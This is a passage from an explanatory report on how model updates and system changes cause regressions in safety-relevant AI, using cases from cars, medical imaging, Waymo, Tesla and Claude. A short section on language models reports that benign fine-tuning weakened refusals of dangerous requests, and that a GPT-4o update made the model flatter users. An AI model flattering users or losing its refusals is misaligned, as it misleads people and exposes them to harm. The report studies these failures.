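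Stowe and colleagues measured the effect of a badly fitted camera. They moved the camera from one saloon car to another of similar size, which changed its tilt by a few degrees and its height by a few centimetres. Without recalibration, the camera placed a parked car a few metres from its true position and detected the car at a shorter range.

They also tested emergency braking in three cars by driving at 25 mph towards a soft dummy car. They left the camera clear and covered the radar with materials that imitated dirt or a poor bumper repair, such as body filler with mesh. Two of the cars warned and braked every time. The third did neither in six of its 14 trials with a covered radar, even though it also combined radar with a camera. Its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, still worked with every material. A driver could easily have assumed from this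 that emergency braking worked too, although the car did display system errors during the braking tests.

Ascential's *The importance of ADAS calibration for collision prevention and road safety* (2025) describes the most direct test of skipped recalibration, carried out on a track with a Nissan Altima. One of Ascential's own brands, which sells calibration equipment, commissioned the test, so the company had an interest in the result. After testers disturbed the camera and radar and left them uncalibrated, the car gave no lane warnings and hit the target car in every run without braking. When testers deliberately calibrated the car badly, it still avoided every collision, but its average warning distance for the right-hand lane line fell from 19 to 9 centimetres.

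Some results don't fit the company's message. The car hit the pedestrian dummy in some runs with its original factory calibration, but in none after the bad calibration. Ascential attributes this to wear over the car's first 12,900 miles. However, *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* (2023), from the US insurers' crash-testing institute, IIHS, cites insurance data in which Subaru and Honda systems kept their benefit for more than five years, so chance variation between runs is at least as likely an explanation.

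Ascential also repeats a claim, credited to IIHS, that a camera error of 0.6 degrees cuts the reaction time of emergency braking by 60%. FenderBender's *IIHS Research Shows Risk of Uncalibrated ADAS Tech* (2018) covers an IIHS finding about a Honda Civic whose camera was 0.4 to 0.6 degrees off. It describes a lane warning that sounded when the car seemed to be in the middle of its lane, and mentions braking problems, but gives no reaction times. The same tester found no such trouble with 12 other windscreens, some from outside suppliers.

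*Advanced driver assistance systems not always reliable in long-term operation* (TÜV Rheinland, 2021) reports track tests of lane keeping with wrongly calibrated cameras, damaged windscreens and aged parts. At times the car crossed lane markings with no warning or correction. TÜV Rheinland, which sells vehicle inspections, argues for more of them.

An attentive driver can correct much of a lane-keeping error. Romano reports in *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior* that a camera error of 0.66 metres moved the car's average position by only 0.1 metres, though by 0.2 metres for some drivers. The drivers made more steering corrections to stay in lane, a protection that a car without an attentive driver would lack.

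Problems after repairs seem to be common. In the IIHS survey of nearly 500 owners, about two-thirds of those whose repair included a new windscreen reported trouble with the technology afterwards. Owners also reported more trouble when the repair had included calibration. Garages may calibrate badly, or the repairs that need calibration may be the harder ones. The survey's designer told Autobody News that the survey can't show how widespread the problem is across all cars.

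This evidence comes from test tracks and owners' reports, not from investigations of crashes. It also concerns whole cars, so the tests can't show how much of a failure is due to an AI component. A thick repair over a radar, for example, weakens the signal whether the software was trained on data or written by a programmer.

### Whether robust training solves the problem

Developers can train a model on pictures from many machines and add artificial changes in sharpness and noise, so that it learns to ignore such differences. If this training works, a sensor update should be harmless. Some systems do handle such differences well, such as the two cars that braked every time.

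Shear wave elastography uses ultrasound to measure how fast a vibration travels through a breast lump. It travels faster through stiffer tissue, and cancers tend to be stiff. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of model on measurements from 1,288 patients, taken with the original software. They then tested the models on 385 other patients, each measured with both the original software and an update. For the same lumps, the average first reading was 2.95 metres per second with the original software and 4.80 with the update.

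One model had poorly calibrated scores, and the team did not compare it further. Of the other three, two improved. The AUROC of a logistic regression rose from 0.902 to 0.941, and that of a model built from many decision trees rose from 0.872 to 0.934. The third, a regression model called MARS, fell from 0.894 to 0.847, though this decline only just reached statistical significance. The manufacturer had designed the update to separate harmless lumps from cancers more clearly, and two of the models could use the better data without retraining. All three had the same training data, and nobody could have predicted from that data alone which would benefit.

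Even the two models that improved might need new thresholds, because such a large rise in readings could push the scores of some harmless lumps above the old thresholds.

Broad training did not prevent failures in the breast-screening products. Mia was trained on images from four manufacturers' machines, including the make used in Scotland. The product in the Swiss study was trained on about six million images from more than 100 sites, and Google also deliberately used a varied collection. All three products did better with new thresholds, but the one in the Swiss study still performed poorly on one make of machine. Training on varied images probably makes failures rarer, but developers cannot include images from software that does not exist yet.

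Mackenzie and colleagues favour training on the raw X-ray data, which changes less from one software version to the next. Hospitals would first have to start storing it. Training on it would remove much of the risk from new image processing, but a different dose, detector or anti-scatter grid would still change the model's input.

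## Retraining that helps on average and harms in some cases

A new version of a model can be more accurate than the old one and still fail on cases that the old one got right. Engineers have long used the word "regression" in ordinary software for any case or function that worked before an update and fails after it. With a learned model, they can count regressions one input at a time. A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse.

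### Counting what an update repairs and breaks

Suppose a developer runs both versions on the same test cases. The old model's correct answers are the cases that both versions get right plus the negative flips. The new model's correct answers are the cases that both get right plus the positive flips. Subtracting the old total from the new one cancels the shared cases, which leaves:

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

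Each rate here is a share of all test cases. Some researchers instead divide negative flips by only the cases the old model got right, so published rates are not always comparable.

Suppose a pedestrian detector gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right, and its retrained version gets 9,600 right. The table shows one breakdown that fits these totals.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
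| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 |

The update repaired 300 cases and broke 200, so accuracy rose by one percentage point. Accuracy would have risen by the same amount if the update had repaired 100 cases and broken none, or repaired 500 and broken 400. The developer has to compare the two versions image by image to find out which happened.

Now suppose that 250 of the images show someone crossing a wet road at dusk, and that these include all 200 broken cases and none of the repaired ones. The old model got 240 of the 250 right and the new one gets 40, so accuracy in this situation falls from 96% to 16%. On the other 9,750 images, it rises from 95% to 98%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would approve the new model, even though it would make the car dangerous on wet roads at dusk.

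Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026), in *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, found a much milder version of this pattern. They further trained one of Google's Gemma models to answer multiple-choice questions about pictures from a car's cameras. On 5,519 test questions, the update corrected 215 wrong answers and made 124 right answers wrong, raising accuracy from 73.8% to 75.4%. The model answered more questions correctly about routine perception and prediction (500 of 691, up from 459) but fewer about how a dangerous situation would develop (530 of 659, down from 542).

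Rickesh and colleagues attribute the loss of 12 correct answers to a training reward that gave every correct answer the same value, but they did not test a reward that gave more weight to hazards. The loss could also be due to chance. The model improved in the other four safety-critical categories, and across all five it got 17 more questions right than before.

### Forgetting

When engineers fine-tune a model on new pictures alone, the training changes parameters that the model also uses for old pictures, but does not penalize errors on them. Including old examples in the training set helps. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a study of hospital records in which retraining on the full history was more robust than repeated updates on recent data. Repeated updates could also increase false positives while the AUROC looked stable.

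Adding new categories can have a similar effect. A classifier scores each category and chooses the highest. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* that adding categories shrinks the margin by which the correct category outscores the others. A detector that used to recognise a cyclist by a narrow margin might label the same cyclist a "scooter rider" once its developers add that category.

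Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measure forgetting question by question, on 12 benchmarks, in almost 30 combinations of language model and further training. They object to averages because recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They also correct for guessing, because a model that guesses among four options before and after the further training would be right the first time and wrong the second on about 19% of questions (25% × 75%), which would look like forgetting even though it never knew the answers.

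After this correction, most of the training caused low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier research had suggested and usually less in larger models. Some of the measured losses may reflect answers that are hard for a test to extract rather than lost knowledge. For example, a model specialised in programming might name the right president and then continue writing code.

### Equally good models that disagree

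Retraining can make a component fail on cases it used to handle, even when the data stay the same. Retraining usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of some parameters, and many different sets of parameters fit the data about equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows, with examples from computer vision and medicine, that models with equally good test results can behave very differently in use.

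*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements are corrected errors and half are new errors, as the paper assumes, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce new errors on about 5% of the images without changing the overall accuracy.

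Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 versions of each of several medical image classifiers, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models in the main experiments from the best model in their group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 versions did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one blood-cell classifier to 50% for one breast-ultrasound classifier.

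The 50% figure overstates the effect of a single update, because an image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 models gives a different result. The models were also less alike than "statistically indistinguishable" suggests. Accuracy on breast ultrasound varied by up to 16% between versions, and the test set was too small to show that the difference was real.

These experiments suggest that a developer can investigate a negative flip by repeating the retraining several times with different random starts. If every version fails on wet roads at dusk, the cause is probably the new data or the training objective. If only one version fails, the cause is probably chance in that training run.

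### Labels that the old model influenced

A model in use changes what people do, which affects the outcomes it is later retrained on. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients do not get ECMO, and they die. Engineers then retrain the model on these deaths, and it predicts a 0% chance of survival for the next such patient, whom ECMO might have saved.

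The retrained model would look accurate because its predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes the general point that a model's measured performance can stay good after deployment while its use causes harm.

Successful treatment distorts the data in the opposite direction. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms will develop dangerously low blood pressure unless treated early. The old model scores this pattern 0.60, above the alarm threshold of 0.30. Staff treat these patients, and only 15 deteriorate. If engineers retrain on these records without accounting for the treatment, the new model scores the same pattern 0.15 and the alarm does not sound. Staff then have no warning about the next 100 patients, and up to 60 deteriorate. A test on recent records would not reveal the danger, because those records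 contain the same distortion.

HealthDay (2023) reports a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining. The size of the loss depends on how the simulated doctors respond to predictions, so it may be larger or smaller in real hospitals. The researchers argue in *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* (University of Michigan IHPI) that the problem also affects predictive models outside medicine.

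### A tuberculosis reader with a new scale

Retraining can also move a model's scores to a different scale. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran an old and a new version of a commercial product on the same chest X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive for tuberculosis in a laboratory test. The median score rose from 0.35 with the old version to 0.61 with the new one.

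| Version and threshold | People with TB flagged (of 280) | People without TB flagged (of 2,428) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.217 | 253 | 1,315 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
| New, 0.217 | 270 | 1,868 | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| New, 0.480 | 253 | 1,380 | 90.4% | 43.2% |

A clinic that installed the new version but kept the old threshold would send 570 more people for laboratory tests, an increase of 36%, and find 17 more cases. A programme with spare laboratory capacity might welcome that trade-off, but one without it could run out of tests without anyone there having decided to accept that risk.

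Raising the threshold to 0.480 made the new version perform as well as the old one, but no better. The new version's AUROC was higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.76, but most of the gain came at thresholds where the model would miss too many cases for screening.

The reverse mistake, returning to the old version but keeping a threshold near 0.50, would be more dangerous. On the old version, 26% of the people with tuberculosis scored below 0.50, so a clinic that did this would miss about a quarter of people with the disease.

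The figures would differ in general screening, because radiologists had already flagged most people in the sample as needing a test. The shift in scores is a more reliable finding, because both versions read the same images and other studies have found similar shifts in two competing products. Codlin and colleagues complain that developers give clinics little guidance on what each new version changes.

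### A mammography update in Norway

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial product that rates cancer risk from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest, on 117,709 past screening examinations. The study included 737 cancers that radiologists found at screening and 200 interval cancers, which were found within two years of a screening that had not found them. The AUROC for both groups together rose from 0.908 with version 1.7 to 0.928 with version 2.1.

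| | Screen-detected cancers (737) | Interval cancers (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 with version 1.7 | 642 | 90 |
| Rose to 10 after the update | 58 | 23 |
| Fell below 10 after the update | 11 | 24 |
| Score of 10 with version 2.1 | 689 | 89 |

The number of interval cancers in the highest category changed by one, but 47 women's cancers moved into or out of that category. Larsen and colleagues call it surprising that some screen-detected cancers scored lower after the update. Retrained image classifiers disagree so often, however, that some lower scores were to be expected.

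How much each loss matters depends on who else reads the images. Radiologists had found all 11 of the screen-detected cancers whose scores fell, and would probably find similar ones again if they still read every image. For 20 of the 24 interval cancers, both radiologists had rated the images as normal, so the old version's high score might have been the only warning. Even so, following it up might not have found the cancer, because some interval cancers are not visible at the earlier screening. The study was retrospective, so neither version affected any woman's care.

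### Safety behaviour in language models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even if the new data are harmless. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with first showing this. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, and the models then refused less often. The 2026 paper reports a similar drop in refusals in models that take audio input, though a model's vulnerability depends on the design of its audio encoder.

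*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model for one task may change what it refuses outside that task. If a hospital fine-tuned an assistant to book appointments, testing it on bookings would not show whether it still refused to recommend drug doses. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) treats this loss of refusals and ordinary forgetting as effects of the same kind of update, and proposes a way to bound both. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and later withdrew it. The fine-tuning studies measure refusals rather than accidents, so they show that a safeguard can weaken but not how often people are harmed as a result.

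### Attempts to prevent negative flips

By 2016, researchers were writing about "predictive churn", the changes in a model's predictions from one version to the next. In 2020, Yan and colleagues at Amazon formally defined the negative flip and proposed a remedy based on distillation, in which one model is trained partly to copy another's outputs. Copying everything would preserve the old model's errors, so they gave extra weight to the training examples it had got right. When they trained the same network twice on the same data, their method cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and left the error rate at about 30%. Averaging the outputs of a group of networks cut the negative flip rate to 1.7% but took about 16 times as many parameters.

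Methods developed since then reduce negative flips but do not eliminate them. For updates that add categories, Ricci and colleagues add a bonus to the new categories' scores during training, which forces the network to learn wider margins for the old ones, and remove the bonus afterwards. They also distill from both the old model and an ordinary new one. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, this reduced the negative flip rate from 9.2% to 6.1% with almost no change in overall error. For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) reports up to 40% fewer negative flips for some updates, but only 1% to 5% fewer when the new version was much stronger than the old.

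Customers of AI companies usually can't use these methods, because they receive a finished model. Many switch to a new version by changing only the model's name in their program. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested such a switch in software that judges whether a document answers a search query. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly.

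A customer could keep both versions and send risky cases to the old one if there were a way to recognise them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates of small open models and found none that worked everywhere. Low confidence in the new model's answer worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and programming.

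Confidence also predicted negative flips much less well under realistic conditions. On one multiple-choice benchmark, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.85 among questions that the old model had answered correctly, but about 0.6 over all questions. The lower figure is the realistic one, because nobody knows in service which questions the old model got right. Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, which undoes positive flips as well as negative ones. Of the three trials they describe in detail, only one brought a clear gain, of about three problems in a set of 164.

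### Whether a better average justifies the losses

Withholding the detector's update, which repairs 300 cases and breaks 200, would leave 100 more errors in service. The people the old model fails matter as much as those the new one fails. Updates can also bring large gains. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025) followed a product in Moscow through repeated testing and updating. Its sensitivity rose from 62% to 85% and its specificity from 84% to 93%. The test set held only 100 examinations, and developers could revise a model and try again, so some of the gain may not carry over to new patients. Even so, keeping the first version would probably have meant more missed cancers.

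Some negative flips also matter less than they seem. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that if equally accurate models give very different predictions for a person, none of them can predict reliably for that person. In that case the old model's correct answer was partly luck, and sending the case to a human would be better than keeping the old model.

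The objection fails when the new errors are much more harmful than the old ones, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure. In the detector example, the update repairs 300 cases and breaks 200, so it does more harm than good if a new error is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a repaired one. If the old model braked for 300 shadows and the new one misses 200 pedestrians, each new error is far more than 1.5 times as harmful.

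*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a detector places a truck farther away than it is. The paper warns that a better score on a standard benchmark may not mean fewer dangerous errors. It also finds that fine-tuning that accounts for safety improved ordinary accuracy, so developers do not always have to choose between safety and accuracy.

The new errors may also affect people for whom the model already performs poorly. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. At one fixed threshold, a product correctly cleared 87% of people who had never had the disease but only 37% of those who had had it before, because old scars can look like active disease. Two products were about 13 percentage points less sensitive in people with HIV. An update that lowers the scores could therefore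 add missed cases among people with HIV, whose disease these products already miss more often.

An update can also help such a group. In Ho Chi Minh City, the new version's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for people with past tuberculosis and stayed at 0.81 for everyone else. Chen and colleagues want each programme to decide, with the communities affected, what performance is acceptable for each group, rather than requiring equal error rates.

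Besides releasing the update or keeping the old version, developers can often retrain the model in a way that protects the cases the update made worse. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto et al., 2025) describes a case at Fujitsu in which engineers had to update a classifier of car images without any regression in one class. They changed the training objective to protect that class and suppressed the regressions. The developers of the pedestrian detector could protect its performance on wet roads at dusk in the same way, but only if they had evaluated those images separately and noticed that performance had dropped.

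## How a change in one part upsets the rest of the system

If a retrained detector misses pedestrians on wet roads at dusk, a thorough test of the detector would reveal the fault. Other updates are harder to check because the changed part works well on its own, and problems appear only when another part uses its output.

### Interaction hazards

An interaction hazard arises when every part of a system meets its own specification, but a change to one part breaks an assumption that another part depends on. Suppose a car's developers install a new pedestrian detector that is more accurate but takes 150 milliseconds to process a picture instead of 50. The unchanged braking program still treats each reported position as 50 milliseconds old. A car approaching a pedestrian at 20 metres per second travels two metres in the extra 100 milliseconds, so the program places the pedestrian two metres too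 far away. The car therefore brakes late, even though the detector passes its accuracy tests and the braking program works as designed.

The anti-theft device that stranded rental cars on the Washington ferries had a similar effect, because the ferry system depended on drivers being able to start their cars at the port.

Problems of this kind are often the result of poor specification. If the detector's specification had included a 50-millisecond limit, the new version would have failed to meet it. Poor specification was also the most common primary cause in HSE's old study of control systems. But engineers can write down only the assumptions they know about. A program may depend on a regularity in a learned component's output that nobody designed, such as low scores for parked buses, and nobody will list it as a requirement until an update removes it.

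### Waymo and the school buses

The best-documented example comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers must wait. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on while the signals were still active.

Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its formal notice of a safety defect to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software already had features to stop a car from impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, and those features had not caused this behaviour before. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a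 school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

Even a better prediction could upset the rest of the system. In a hypothetical example, a car clears the way whenever the probability that a priority vehicle is about to move exceeds 0.50. The old prediction method gives a bus at a stop a probability of 0.30, so the car waits. The new method takes better account of how soon buses usually leave and gives 0.60. The bus may well leave shortly, but the car now drives past it while children are still crossing. A test of prediction accuracy would count the update as an improvement.

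Waymo does not say whether its real predictions became more accurate, or whether it had retrained a model or rewritten ordinary code. The filing is good evidence that a change in one part upset another, but it does not show that every part met its specification.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the software release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
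| 25 September | First of 12 related traffic citations |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events, identify the behaviour and write a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to deploy the fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
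| 10 December | Waymo submits the filing |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo reported no collisions related to the behaviour. It also pointed out that the sensors that detect and avoid people kept working while a car passed a bus, which reduces the danger but does not remove it. The Robot Report quotes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, describing a Waymo car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, "while the student was still in the road."

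Waymo says its software no longer ranks moving out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus. This fix should last longer than restoring the old predictions would, because a later change to the predictions would not bring back the same conflict.

### School-bus incidents after the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* says the Austin district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, bringing the district's count for the school year to 19. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving, but Waymo refused, saying it believed the fixes were sufficient. Because the company took 12 days to update all its cars, some of the five incidents may have involved cars still running the old version.

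Old software can't explain the incidents after 17 November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, which is an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, not a finding that it failed. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, and quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

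Without the total number of incidents and their dates, it is hard to tell from "most" whether the fix helped. Incidents could have become much rarer after the fix and still outnumbered the earlier ones, because the defective release was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA could draw on almost a year of incidents afterward.

At least one later incident came about differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a message to a remote human assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed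 the bus during the same stop, and nobody crashed.

The software stopped, sent a query and followed the answer, so changing which rule took priority would not have prevented this. There is also no sign that an update caused it. The NTSB's account is preliminary. Its investigation, which also covers the other Austin incidents, was still open in November 2026, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

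The August release is still a well-supported cause of incidents in autumn 2025, since Waymo itself identified both the change and how it led to them, but it does not explain every case of a Waymo car passing a school bus.

### A sleeping chip in Tesla's cars

The problem behind Tesla's October 2021 recall came from ordinary software around the neural networks. Tesla gives an almost hour-by-hour account in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

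On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent firmware version 2021.36.5.2 to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving Beta driver-assistance software. The cars have two computer chips, one of which goes into a low-power state in certain parked modes. With the new firmware, communication between the chips could fail when the car woke up. The neural networks that process video on one chip then ran less consistently than intended, and the car sometimes calculated a negative velocity for other vehicles. This could set off false collision warnings and emergency braking.

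"Negative velocity", which the filing does not define, presumably means that a vehicle ahead seemed to be coming towards the car. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind a lorry at the same speed. The gap stays constant, so there is no reason to brake. If the software estimates the lorry's velocity as minus 5 metres per second, the two appear to be closing at 35 metres per second, with a collision 1.3 seconds away. An emergency braking program that receives this estimate responds correctly by braking, but the car behind may then run into the Tesla.

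Drivers began reporting false alarms on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, Tesla disabled the warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening, tested a corrected version overnight and began sending it out on Monday. By 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 recalled cars had the corrected version. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. As with Michigan's sepsis alarm, switching off the false warnings also removed real ones, and some drivers briefly had no automatic emergency braking.

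Unlike the Waymo case, this one involved a real malfunction, which was in the link between the chips. Tesla repaired that link, and the filing mentions no retraining. Engineers who tested the networks on recorded video would probably have found nothing wrong, and a test drive could also have missed the fault unless the car had just come out of one of those modes.

Tesla found its problem in a day, whereas Waymo needed weeks. One likely reason is that a driver notices when a car brakes unnecessarily and complains. When a driverless car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, there is no driver to report it.

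### Worse answers from an unchanged language model

The same kinds of fault occur in systems that produce only text. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic traced a decline in the quality of its Claude language models' answers in August and September 2025 to three bugs in the software and servers that run the models.

One bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among the servers, which unintentionally misrouted more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

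The third bug is closer to an interaction hazard. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and a separate program picks one of the likelier options. In December 2024, engineers found that the likeliest option sometimes disappeared before the program chose, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove what they took to be the root cause and deleted the workaround, which seemed unnecessary after the fix. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the likeliest options, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. This fault was a latent condition, like the wrongly set pressure alarm on the chemical tank, and a reasonable code cleanup exposed it.

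Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The third bug also appeared intermittently, depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Users' complaints seemed contradictory because the three bugs affected different platforms at different rates. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

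Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes similar problems in spring 2026. To cut computing costs, engineers had Claude Code delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. A bug made it delete old reasoning at every later step too, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic places the bug "at the intersection" of the tool's handling of past messages, the interface to the model and the model's extended reasoning.

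Engineers also added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing showed no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Because the instruction was only a few lines of English, an organisation might not think of it as a change to a safety-relevant component.

Neither account mentions physical harm, and both come from Anthropic, the company responsible. They are still useful evidence because the company had little to gain from describing how its own tests failed.

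### The human operator as an unchanged part

People who work with an AI component learn when to trust it. If its developers then change it, those habits may not suit the new version, just as the braking program's assumed delay was too short for the slower detector.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make worse decisions about them than before.

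To test the idea, the researchers paid online workers to play a game in which they sorted objects into defective and not defective with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

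After 75 of the 150 objects, some groups received a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. The calculation below uses the game's payments to show how a worker would fare over 100 objects if she had learned the old Marvin's errors perfectly and did not change her habits.

| Version of Marvin | Accepted answers that are right | Accepted answers that are wrong | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
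| Old, 80% accurate | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New, 85% accurate, no new errors | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New, 85% accurate, all errors new | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |

In the last row, Marvin makes fewer mistakes than before, but the worker accepts all of them. She also earns nothing on the 20 objects that Marvin used to get wrong and now gets right, because she still has those answers computed instead of accepting Marvin's.

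The effect was less extreme with real workers because they adapted. But teams whose updated Marvin made new kinds of error did worse than teams that kept the old, less accurate version, because the workers had to learn a new set of weaknesses. Teams did better with an update that introduced no new errors.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. It falls as negative flips increase. When they used ordinary retraining on data about reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, although accuracy, measured by AUROC, improved each time. Their first models were trained on only 200 examples and the replacements on 5,000, so most real updates would probably be less disruptive.

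Workers could not become experts at the game because the researchers assigned the correct answers at random, whereas a doctor may notice that a recommendation looks odd. But the workers learned at once whether each answer was right. A doctor would have to wait weeks to find out whether a patient returned, so she would take longer to discover the new model's errors.

Later research supports parts of this account but does not directly replicate the fall in team performance. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs using face recognition software. Each search used either a model from 2017 or a much better one from 2021, and participants were not told which. When asked whether the model had changed since the previous search, they were right 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

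The better model did not make participants worse at the task. Their precision, the share of their chosen matches that were correct, stayed at about 81%. They found 63% of the correct matches in the search results with the new model, compared with 56% with the old one. Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement. But the measure leaves out correct matches that a model failed to retrieve, and the old model missed more of these, so the real gain for person and model together was probably larger. Each person made only eight searches, too few to form the habits of a doctor who has used one model for a year, so the study is a weak test of whether old habits do harm. It is better evidence that users can fail to notice a large change.

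Telling users about an update may not be enough, because people tend to assume it is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct the behaviour of a software agent in a simple computer game and then choose between its old and new versions. The researchers warned them that updates could make the agent worse. When an update did make it worse overall, only 42% of people chose the better version after watching both play the board on which they had given their corrections. Among people who watched both play a board where the versions' scores differed most, 73% chose the better one.

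Some of the 42% result may reflect participants sensibly judging a misleading example, because an update can help on one board but do harm across the rest. This suggests that hospitals could show doctors the patients for whom the two versions disagree most, though the participants were not experts and results from a game may not carry over to a hospital.

### A recall that names no release

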